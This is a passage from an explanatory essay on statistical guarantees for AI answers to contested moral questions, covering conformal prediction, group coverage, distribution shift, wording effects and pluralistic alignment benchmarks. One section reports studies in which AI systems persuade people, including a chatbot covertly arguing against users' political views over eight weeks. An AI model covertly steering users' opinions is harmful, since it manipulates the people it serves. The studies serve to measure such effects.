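A developer can also train a model to predict disagreement and use conformal prediction to allow for its errors. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, did this with comments from the same source that Yadav later used. If a is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, its disagreement score is

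1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|,

which is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.6 for a 70/30 split and 1 for an even split. The system predicts a range that should contain the observed score 90% of the time. It sends a comment to a human moderator if the prediction set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the top of the disagreement range is above a threshold that moderators choose.

The ranges were valid but wide, averaging about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 even with one of the better methods. A range that wide, centered on a prediction of 0.6, runs from 0.28 to 0.92, which covers everything from an 86/14 split to a 54/46 split. With a threshold that caught 85% of the ambiguous comments, the system also flagged about 56% of the others.

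The 90% is an average over all comments, so the misses could all be contested ones. If a fifth of comments are contested, the system could fail to flag half of them.

A developer can limit the share of contested questions that a system answers by calibrating on contested questions alone. With 99 of them, the developer sorts their predicted disagreement scores from lowest to highest and has the system decline any question that scores at or above the tenth. By the same ranking argument as in ordinary conformal prediction, a new contested question scores below that cutoff, so the system answers it, at most 10% of the time. A question counts as contested here if a panel like the one used for calibration would split on it. If the model predicts disagreement as poorly as the moderation system did, it will also decline a large share of settled questions.

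### Is declining neutral?

Critics of abstention can point out that declining to answer also has consequences, and can favour whoever already has the power to act. A comment that nobody removes stays online. If the assistant declines the care-home question, the family still has to decide, and a brother who controls his mother's money may decide alone.

Choosing which questions to decline isn't neutral either. Calling a question contested suggests that more than one answer deserves consideration, while answering it suggests that it is settled. A system that answers only where people agree would also answer confidently when nearly everyone makes the same moral mistake. If it had been calibrated on a population that overwhelmingly approved of slavery, it would have defended slavery and begun declining the question only once abolitionists had become numerous.

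A defender can accept all this and reply that giving a verdict isn't neutral either. An assistant that gives millions of people the same verdict on a question that splits them 55/45 probably influences the dispute more than one that declines. An assistant that declines can still help by explaining what care costs and what the law allows, or by setting out the main views. This reply is strongest for conflicts of values. It is weaker when someone needs a decision quickly and has nobody else to ask, because a list of considerations may not help them much.

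A different objection is that escalating a contested question to someone else doesn't make its answer any truer. In the cascade, a stronger model is only more likely to match the human label. A human moderator who rules on a comment that splits raters evenly will still disagree with half of them. Yadav accepts this and describes escalation as a "liability/authority shift" that may not recover any objective truth.

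But a decision can be legitimate without settling what is true. A moderator can ask for context, hear an appeal and take responsibility for the result. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite Tarleton Gillespie, who suggested leaving controversial cases to people because societies depend on continually reconsidering their values, not on perfect consensus. This defence works only if the person who receives the question has some right to decide it. A moderator has that right over a platform's rules, but not over where someone's mother should live. The assistant would have to leave the care-home decision to the family, and to the mother herself if she is still able to make it.

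These replies assume that the system recognizes contested questions. Yadav warns that escalating only low-confidence cases can hide disputed ones from the people who should review them. The model in the audit was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided raters, so it would have decided many of them without human review. An overall answer rate wouldn't reveal this. To detect it, a developer has to collect several judgments on each test question and report the answer rate separately for questions where those judgments differ.

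## For whom, and for how long, does the guarantee hold?

Suppose that on every moral question, 90% of a population gives one answer and the other 10%, always the same people, gives the opposite answer. A system that returns only the majority's answer covers 90% of the population's judgments, so it meets a 90% guarantee of aggregated coverage, but it never covers the minority's judgments. A developer could build such a system by accident. If the minority were 9%, split conformal prediction with plenty of calibration data would return only the majority's answer, because the majority's labels alone would reach the 90% target.

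Suppose instead that there is no fixed minority, and each person disagrees with the majority on a tenth of the questions. Every question still splits 90/10 and the system returns the same sets, but those sets now contain each person's judgment on nine questions in ten. A developer who has kept only the label distributions can't tell this population from one with a fixed minority.

A model can predict the overall split perfectly and still be badly wrong about every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that reflect differing human values, gives a hypothetical example with two equally large groups. Members of the first choose option A 80% of the time and members of the second 20% of the time, but the model predicts the reverse. Its prediction for the whole population is 50%, which is exactly right, although it is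 off by 60 points for each group. A developer who calibrated a band around the overall share would find no error. The mistake would become apparent only when the assistant told a user what people like her think, or when the developer compared the predictions with the labels group by group.

### Why no method can cover every question

The 90% coverage guarantee holds on average, across questions and people. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each question and each person unless its prediction sets are useless. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved this, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

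The proof starts with a yes-or-no question that has never come up before in exactly this form, which is true of most long messages that users type. The calibration set therefore has no label for it. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the label for this question is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method must treat the question in the same way. To reach 90% coverage in both, it has to include "yes" in its prediction set at least 90% of the time and "no" at least 90% of the time. The prediction set therefore contains at least 1.8 of the two answers on average, the same as for labels decided by coin tosses. The full proof changes the labels in a tiny neighbourhood of inputs, so that the change has some chance of mattering. If the label can be any number, the same argument shows that the average range must be infinitely long.

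The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur. If thousands of users will ask the same question, the developer can collect labels for that question alone and calibrate on them, but this amounts to an opinion poll. If the developer instead assumes that similar questions get similar labels, coverage for each question can approach the target as the data grow, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

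Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least protect every subgroup above a certain size, say 10% of cases. One crude way is to make the overall miss rate very low. If a system misses at most 1% of all cases, a group that makes up 10% of cases has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if all the misses fall within it. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better while protecting every possible subgroup, because these include groups that nobody would think of naming, such as one made up mostly of the cases the system happens to miss.

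In the population with the fixed 10% minority, the crude method requires 99% coverage overall. The system reaches this by returning both answers on nine questions in ten, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The set then includes the minority's judgment 90% of the time, but only because users get both answers that often.

### Protecting groups named in advance

If a developer can list the groups that matter and those groups don't overlap, the developer can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration items and apply it to new cases from that group. The ranking argument works within each group as it does for the whole population, so coverage is at least 90% in every group.

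Most groups overlap. A retired nurse who is Catholic and once looked after her father belongs to at least four. Splitting the population into every combination of age, religion and experience avoids overlap but leaves few labels in each group. Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for every group and use the most cautious one that applies to the case. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, point out that this can make sets much larger than necessary when some groups are harder to predict than others. If one of the nurse's groups were hard to predict, her sets would be larger even if the others were easy.

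Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by fitting all the groups at once. The threshold for a case is a base value plus an adjustment for each group it belongs to. They choose the adjustments that minimize the pinball loss, an asymmetric penalty. At a 90% target, a label whose nonconformity score is above the threshold costs 0.9 for each unit of distance, and one whose score is below it costs 0.1. If the developer raises one group's adjustment slightly, the average loss in that group changes at the rate

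(share of the group's labels covered) − 0.9.

At the minimum, this rate must be zero for every group, so every group's coverage is 90%, apart from sampling error. On US census data from the ten largest states, with groups based on race and gender, the method came closer to the target in each group than a single threshold or the most cautious threshold did.

Sometimes the developer has no list of groups. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function that varies from question to question. Let a be the miss rate among questions similar to a given one, where the developer decides what counts as similar. Ordinary calibration limits the average of a. Lee and Ren instead require

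(E[aᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ α,

usually with k = 2. Squaring gives high miss rates more influence. At α = 0.1, an ordinary guarantee allows a miss rate of 50% around a fifth of all questions, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With k = 2, the miss rate can be that high around at most 4% of questions, since 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.1². The guarantee is exact for finite samples and doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it still permits a few questions with very high miss rates and doesn't identify them.

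### When the groups are made up of judges

In most of this research, a group is a set of inputs, such as patients under 25. On contested questions, the groups that matter are usually groups of people who do the labeling. People who have cared for an ill parent may label the same question differently from people who haven't, so a threshold that depends only on the question can't distinguish between the two groups.

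The developer can solve this by treating each case as a question–person pair. A calibration item then consists of the care-home question, a particular annotator and her label, and a new case consists of a question and a newly chosen person. "Carers" is now an ordinary group of inputs, containing all the pairs in which the person has been a carer, so the methods for groups apply unchanged.

Exchangeability must then hold for the pairs of person and question. If ten annotators each label 100 questions, the developer has 1,000 pairs but only ten people, and a new user isn't exchangeable with them. The data show how those ten people judge new questions, but provide little evidence of how an eleventh person would. Choosing a new person for every calibration item is safest.

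The developer must also decide whether to give each group its own prediction set or everyone the same one. For the fixed 10% minority, separate sets can each contain a single answer and still cover everyone's judgment every time. To cover at least 90% of judgments in both groups, common sets must include each group's answer on at least 90% of questions, so they must include both answers on at least 80%.

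But separate sets require the assistant to know which group a user belongs to, and they leave out the other group's answer. Suppose the sister has been a carer and the brother hasn't. She might receive only "wrong" and he might receive only "permissible", each with a valid 90% guarantee, and neither would learn that another large group disagrees. A common set would at least show each of them both answers.

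Separate sets can also make a group's members seem more alike than they are. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check whose judgments a model gets right, not to assume that a group has one standard view. People who share a minority opinion may also not share any attribute the developer has recorded. Developers can instead group people by their earlier answers, as long as the calibration labels play no part in the grouping.

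Each group also needs enough data. With 100 calibration items per group and α = 0.1, each group's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so roughly one group in 18 gets less than 85% coverage. With 20 groups calibrated on independent data, the chance that at least one falls below 85% is about two in three. Halving the variation takes about four times as much data. Five age bands, two sexes and six religions make 60 combinations, which would require 6,000 judgments at 100 each, many of them from people who are hard to find.

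### Equal coverage can make outcomes less equal

Prediction sets can have equal coverage across groups and still be more useful to some groups than to others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 participants. Some identified people's occupations from photographs, others from short biographies, and the rest identified emotions in recorded speech. A quarter worked without help. The others saw prediction sets built in one of three ways, including ordinary conformal prediction and separate calibration by group. The people in the data were grouped by age for the photographs and by gender for the other two tasks.

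With ordinary prediction sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for photographs of older people. With sets calibrated separately for each group to equalize coverage, the odds rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. Many of the single-group figures, including both for older people, were not statistically significant. But on all three tasks, separate calibration widened the gap between the groups that benefited most and least.

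The likely reason is the size of the sets. The model was worse at recognizing older people's occupations, so it needed more candidates to reach the same coverage for them, and a long list helps less than a short one. On the photographs, separate calibration increased the largest difference in average set size between age groups from 0.75 occupations to 3.16. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers aim for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage.

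These tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could measure who benefited. That can't be measured for contested questions, but they involve the same trade-off. If carers disagree among themselves more than other people do, 90% coverage for both groups gives carers longer lists of answers. Making the lists equally long would leave out more of the carers' judgments.

### When users differ from annotators

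All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. People who ask about care homes probably differ from people who answer annotators' questionnaires, if only because more of them have an ill parent.

If the developer knows how the annotators and users differ, weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues developed in 2019, can correct for the difference. It weights each calibration label by its group's share of the users divided by that group's share of the annotators. If carers are 10% of the annotators and 50% of the users, each carer's label gets a weight of 5 and every other label gets a weight of 0.56. This requires no new labels, only the makeup of the user population. But because a tenth of the labels carry half of the total weight, 1,000 weighted labels give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

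Reweighting assumes that carers who use the assistant judge the way carers on the panel do. It also fails if the panel includes no carers, because the developer then has no carers' judgments to reweight.

The guarantee can also fail when people change their minds. In Gallup's polls, about two-thirds of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, and about 30% did in 2021. A prediction set that contained only the majority's answer in 1996 would have covered most people then and a minority 25 years later. Reweighting by age or religion would correct only the part of the change that came from a different mix of people. If only 5% of judgments change over a year, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, and by less if many of the sets already contain both answers. Without new labels, however, the developer can't know whether 5% or 20% have changed.

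### When the wording changes the verdict

A model's answers can also change when users describe the same problem differently. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them without altering the underlying conflict. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models who was at fault. Small changes, such as an extra irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models were given identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

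The instructions mattered at least as much. The researchers compared three versions that all asked for one of a fixed set of verdicts but differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained itself first. On average, any two versions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When the models received the story without instructions, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. That figure is less certain because a separate language model had to sort the free-form responses into verdicts, but sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. These models are now old. The study also tested four reasoning models from the same period, which still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

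A developer who calibrates an assistant on forced-choice questions and then deploys it in open conversation has calibrated something close to a different system. The developer can fix this by calibrating on messages from real users, under the same instructions the deployed assistant will have. The calibration data then includes variation in wording, which makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

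Human labels also depend on how a question is presented. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 132 people and 22 language models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. People were 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule when the person affected was close to them, 10.5 points when the text described suffering vividly, and 8 points when it spelled out the benefits. For most of the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

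These changes, unlike a new point of view, may justify a different verdict. But they affected people and models differently, and models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did. A developer who calibrated on dilemmas where the hostages are strangers would have no guarantee for dilemmas where the hostages are the user's family.

### When other opinions enter the conversation

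Sometimes the question and the correct label stay the same, and only the model's scores change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions with a 90% coverage target. When the models answered alone, coverage was 90.0%. When they answered after seeing other AI agents all give the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. Many of the models had lowered their probability for the correct answer so far that it dropped out of the prediction set. When the other agents disagreed with each other, coverage stayed above 90%.

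Reweighting can't fix this loss of coverage, because the questions are the same whether or not the models have seen the other agents' answers, so every weight is 1. Calibrating on labelled examples in which the models had seen those answers restored coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The developer must also anticipate this situation and collect examples of it beforehand.

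The models were small, and with a separate threshold for each, one stayed at 90% while another fell to 61%. The questions also had correct answers, unlike the one about the care home. But a user who adds that his whole family agrees with him may have a similar effect on the model's scores. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, adding a sentence in which the narrator reported other people's criticism shifted verdicts toward blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

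### When the system changes people's minds

An assistant can also change the judgments that its guarantee is about. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the view being defended, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

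The effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's view moved support by 21 points. The hidden version had few chances to argue, and for 40% of the people assigned to it, the chatbot never mentioned basic income. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them so far in the real world.

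The lack of openings offers less protection here, because someone who asks whether to move his mother has already raised the subject. But an assistant that answers him isn't under instructions to change his mind. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version made opinions 0.17 standard deviations more positive, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A persistent slant in an assistant's answers could therefore matter if enough people consult it.

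Persuasion can raise coverage as well as lower it. Suppose a question splits people 60/40 and the assistant always defends the majority's answer. If 21% of the dissenters change sides, the majority grows from 60% to about 68% of people, and so does the coverage of a set containing only the majority's answer. A developer who tracked coverage would see an improvement, although the system is no better at predicting what people would have thought without it. If the assistant defended the minority's answer instead, the same set would lose coverage.

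### What fresh labels can repair

A developer can keep up with changing opinions by recalibrating as new labels arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the best-known online method in 2021. It adjusts the error limit after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here αₜ is the limit in use at step t, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the limit, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it slightly. The long-run miss rate approaches α no matter how the data change, even if an adversary chooses them. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 labelled predictions is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of the target.

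The method corrects for changes in users, opinions, wording and the model's own scores, but online methods need labels after the system has made its predictions, as Jung, Noarov and colleagues note. A weather forecaster gets a label every day, but for the care-home question the label is somebody's judgment, most obviously the user's. Users who volunteer a judgment may hold stronger views than other users, and they have all just read the assistant's answer. If the answer persuaded a user, the method records a hit and makes the next sets smaller.

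A developer can avoid this by regularly putting a sample of users' questions to a new panel that hasn't seen the assistant's answers. Comparing the panel's judgments with those of similar users would also give a rough estimate of the assistant's influence. The developer would have to keep paying for panels as long as the system is in use, and people whose views no AI system has influenced will become harder to find.

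Online recalibration also controls only an average over time. In the population with the fixed 10% minority, it could hold coverage at 90% for years without ever including the minority's answer. To prevent that, the developer would have to recalibrate separately for each group, with a steady supply of new labels from each.

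## Can a system guarantee that it represents the range of views?

An assistant that returns only verdicts can leave out the same minority for years. It could instead describe the views people hold on the care-home question and let the user weigh them. Doing this is one aim of pluralistic alignment, the practice of training or designing AI systems to reflect differing human values instead of one aggregate. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

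- Overton pluralism means including every reasonable answer in the response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a reference population would.

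A system can match the distribution of views in a population without showing each user the range of views. If 65% of people approve of moving the mother, an assistant that matches population shares tells 65 users in 100 that the move is permissible and the other 35 that it is wrong, so each user sees only one view.

Most research has focused on matching shares and steering. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 studies, some more than once, and counted 18 entries for matching shares, 16 for steering and only 4 for covering the range of views. None of the three definitions includes an error rate, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to decide what to measure for each.

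### Following a stated perspective

Suppose 30% of carers approve of the move, but a model that has no instructions about perspective answers "permissible" half the time. Told to answer as a carer would, it says "permissible" only 5% of the time. The model has clearly responded to the instruction, but it was 20 points away from real carers and is now 25 points away. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that detects this:

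Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H).

Here P_H is the group's actual distribution of answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without the instruction, P_s is its distribution with the instruction, and D is a measure of distance. In the example, Δ is −5 points. A positive Δ shows only that the instruction moved the model's distribution closer to the group's. If the model had said "permissible" 15% of the time with the instruction, Δ would be +5, but it would still be giving that answer half as often as carers do.

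A guarantee should therefore limit the remaining distance, D(P_s, P_H). The developer can calibrate this limit in the same way as the bands around predicted shares, using the distances between the steered model's answers and those of a panel of carers. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which carers answer like everyone else, because a model that relies on stereotypes will wrongly predict a difference on them.

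If the perspective is a philosophy, such as Kant's ethics, there may be no population to compare responses with. Someone has to judge whether a response follows from the philosophy, and the guarantee is then about that person's judgments.

### Viewpoint coverage and validity

To test whether a response covers the range of views, a developer needs two measures. Let H be the set of views that people in the reference population hold or consider defensible, and let M be the set of views in the response. Then

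viewpoint coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose people hold five distinct views about the care home. An assistant that lists eight views, four of which people hold, has viewpoint coverage of 80% and validity of 50%. It could reach full viewpoint coverage by listing every view it can generate, much as a prediction set is certain to contain the label if it includes every answer. An assistant that gives only the most popular view has validity of 100% but viewpoint coverage of 20%.

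Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, applied the same two measures to creative tasks, including inventing new uses for everyday objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They placed every text in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. A human text counted as covered if a model output lay within a set distance of it. A model output counted as valid if it lay within that distance of a human text. They also scored a second group of people in the same way, because people don't cover everything that other people write.

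The second group covered about 89% of the human texts on each of three tasks, while five fairly small open models covered 35–47% on average. But 94–98% of the models' outputs were valid, compared with 90–93% of the second group's, so a developer who checked only validity would have concluded that the models did better than people. The models mostly missed unusual texts. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased their coverage of uses for objects from 21% to 50% but lowered validity from 97% to 92%.

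Both measures require deciding when two views are the same. Language models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that they tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains.

This becomes a bigger problem when developers train models to raise the score. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating themselves. A model with 3 billion parameters then outscored one with 20 billion. But the reward doesn't include validity, so it doesn't penalize a response for adding a distinct view that nobody holds. Most of the reference views also came from a language model, and people reviewed them afterwards.

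### What OvertonBench found

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoided automatic matching by asking people whether they felt represented. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on US political issues and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants were a representative US sample, and each answered three questions. For each one, they wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight language models represented their view.

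The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group gives the response an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". On gun control, they found six viewpoints. Suppose a response covered only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which 5% supported. It would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint counted in proportion to its supporters, it would score 0.66.

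The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, or roughly two viewpoints in six. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight responses covered it. With viewpoints weighted by support, the average was 0.48. Only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.52, the score a system would get by covering only the largest viewpoint every time.

The models are old now, and part of the shortfall may come from the measure. People who share a viewpoint don't always agree about whether a response represents it, which can keep a large group's average below 4. Each question also had only about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint with 5% support is based on about three people's ratings.

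Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But each comparison used predicted ratings for only one model, so the other seven scores were still the human ones. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh in the human ranking to first in the predicted one.

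### Does covering more views make a response less neutral?

On the political questions, models with higher viewpoint coverage tended to seem more slanted to participants in an earlier study. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. But the comparison included only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

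A much larger study suggests that a response can present opposing views and still seem fair. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral response as one that opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They asked 7,434 people for their positions on US issues such as abortion and immigration, then had them rate AI responses. The most successful type of response gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Average approval of these responses differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and it was less than 10% lower than people's approval of responses that took their own side.

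Stray and colleagues object to OvertonBench's score because it always rises as a response adds views, whereas approval can fall because readers may dislike the added view or the extra length. But their study divided people into two sides on each issue, so it doesn't show whether one response could get equal approval from six groups.

### A guarantee about people

Neither study offers a guarantee, but a developer can get one for a single response quite cheaply. Suppose the developer writes a response to the care-home question, then draws 500 people at random from the reference population and asks each whether their view is in it. Of these, 92% say yes. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the population average, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

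population share ≥ observed share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 500 and δ = 5%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 86.5% of the population would find their view in the response. (The exact binomial bound from the discussion of judges would give nearly 90%.) The guarantee holds however the developer produced the response, and it doesn't require a language model to match or count views.

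The developer must choose the response before drawing the 500 people. If the developer shows them 20 drafts and keeps the most successful one, the calculation must account for 20 chances of a lucky result. The formula then uses ln(20/δ), which increases the margin to 7.7 points and lowers the guarantee to 84.3%.

An assistant writes a new response for each user, so its developer needs a guarantee that averages over questions, which risk control can provide. The developer pairs each calibration question with one randomly chosen person, counts a loss of 1 if that person's view is missing from the response, and raises the number of views per response until the average loss is low enough. The standard proof requires that adding a view never makes anyone feel less represented, which may not be true if responses become long and confusing.

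Both guarantees apply to a share of people, not a share of views. A response that 86.5% of people find satisfactory can still omit a view that 13% hold. To give a separate guarantee for each view, the developer needs to sample enough people who hold it. A sample of 500 includes only about 25 supporters of a view with 5% support, and the Hoeffding margin for 25 people is 24 percentage points.

### A proportional set of statements

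Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, try to build representation into the way a system composes its output. Their system reads the opinions of n participants and produces k statements that represent them in proportion. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has rules for electing a representative committee from a list of candidates. Here every possible statement is a candidate, so the algorithm relies on a language model for two tasks, which Fish and colleagues call queries:

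- A discriminative query predicts how highly a given participant would rate a given statement as an expression of their view.
- A generative query takes a group of participants and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

With 100 participants and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

1. Use a generative query to write the statement whose 20th highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible.
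2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 participants who rate it highest. Assign them to the statement and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining participants until there are five statements.

The result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement must represent the same number of people, up to rounding, and the assignment must not leave out any large group that agrees. This second requirement means that if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement θ or higher, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement θ or higher.

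To prove this, suppose there were such a group of 20, and consider the step at which the algorithm first set aside a member of the group. The whole group was still available then, so the generative query could have produced a statement that all 20 would rate at θ or higher. The 20th highest rating of the statement it did produce must therefore have been at least θ. Everyone set aside at that step, including the group's member, rated the statement at least that highly, which contradicts the assumption.

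This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. If 20 participants agree that the mother's wishes before her illness should decide the matter, only one of them has to get a statement that scores θ or higher, and a group of 19 is guaranteed nothing.

A generative query may also have to read every participant's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query can read only an eighth of them, no fast algorithm can guarantee representation for every possible pattern of opinions. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like religious versus secular, a random sample of participants is enough with high probability, and the sample size doesn't depend on how large the population is.

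### When the language model makes mistakes

The theorem assumes that the language model answers both queries perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o predicts people's ratings of statements about abortion. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. This is fairly accurate, but the theorem doesn't cover a model that makes any mistakes.

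A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. A group has a valid complaint only if it is d times as large as before and its members' assigned statements all fall more than b rating levels short of θ. With d = 2, for example, a group would need 40 of the 100 participants instead of 20. Larger query errors make b and d larger, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do much better.

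The discriminative query's error has to stay below a limit for every participant and every statement. An average error of 0.93 doesn't provide such a limit, because a few predictions could be off by four or five points. The algorithm doesn't need the size of the errors as an input, but without it the developer doesn't know which values of b and d apply. Unlike in conformal prediction, a bad model weakens the guarantee itself.

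Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. In their example of why balance matters, nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and a statement of either opinion takes up a tenth of the permitted length. A set containing each statement once satisfies a weaker form of representation, because everyone finds their opinion in it, but a reader would think that people were evenly divided. Balanced representation requires giving nine tenths of the length to the majority's opinion.

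The experiments have gone well so far. Fish and colleagues drew up five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion, then recruited 100 new people and matched 20 to each statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Because new people rated the finished statements, this result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the queries. Boehmer and colleagues' system beat four simpler methods on four datasets of drug reviews and comments on improving a city.

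### Matching how people split

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores responses according to what people prefer. A single reward model tends to favour whatever the majority prefers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several and give each a weight. If 65% of annotators prefer response A to response B, then reward models with a combined weight of 65% should score A higher. Let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair, and p̂ the combined weight of the reward models that do. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

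E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses.

A small ensemble is enough in principle. Suppose a developer could draw k annotators at random and build a reward model that reproduces each one's preferences exactly. The share of them who prefer A would have an expected squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible draw does no worse than the average. For ε = 0.01, which is a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 reward models suffice for a population of any size. Halpern and colleagues' theorem likewise gives an ensemble size of order 1/ε.

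The argument shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. This is true even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of how people split on every pair of responses. In practice, Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, train each on the errors the previous ones left, and then readjust the weights.

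They tried this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human annotators. Ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that picks a winner. Such a model is bound to do badly on divided pairs because its implied share is always 100% or 0%. If annotators split 63/37, it is off by at least 37 points. A single model that predicts the share doesn't have this limitation.

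Halpern and colleagues also prove that the error on a large enough dataset is close to the error on new comparisons, apart from a constant that reflects the small number of annotators per pair. But current datasets are far too small. For eight reward models that each put a linear layer on top of Llama-3-8B, a billion comparisons would still leave a margin of about 0.29, which is larger than the squared error of always predicting an even split (at most 0.25). The largest of the four datasets has 263,256 comparisons, so the evidence that these ensembles work on new prompts comes from the experiments.

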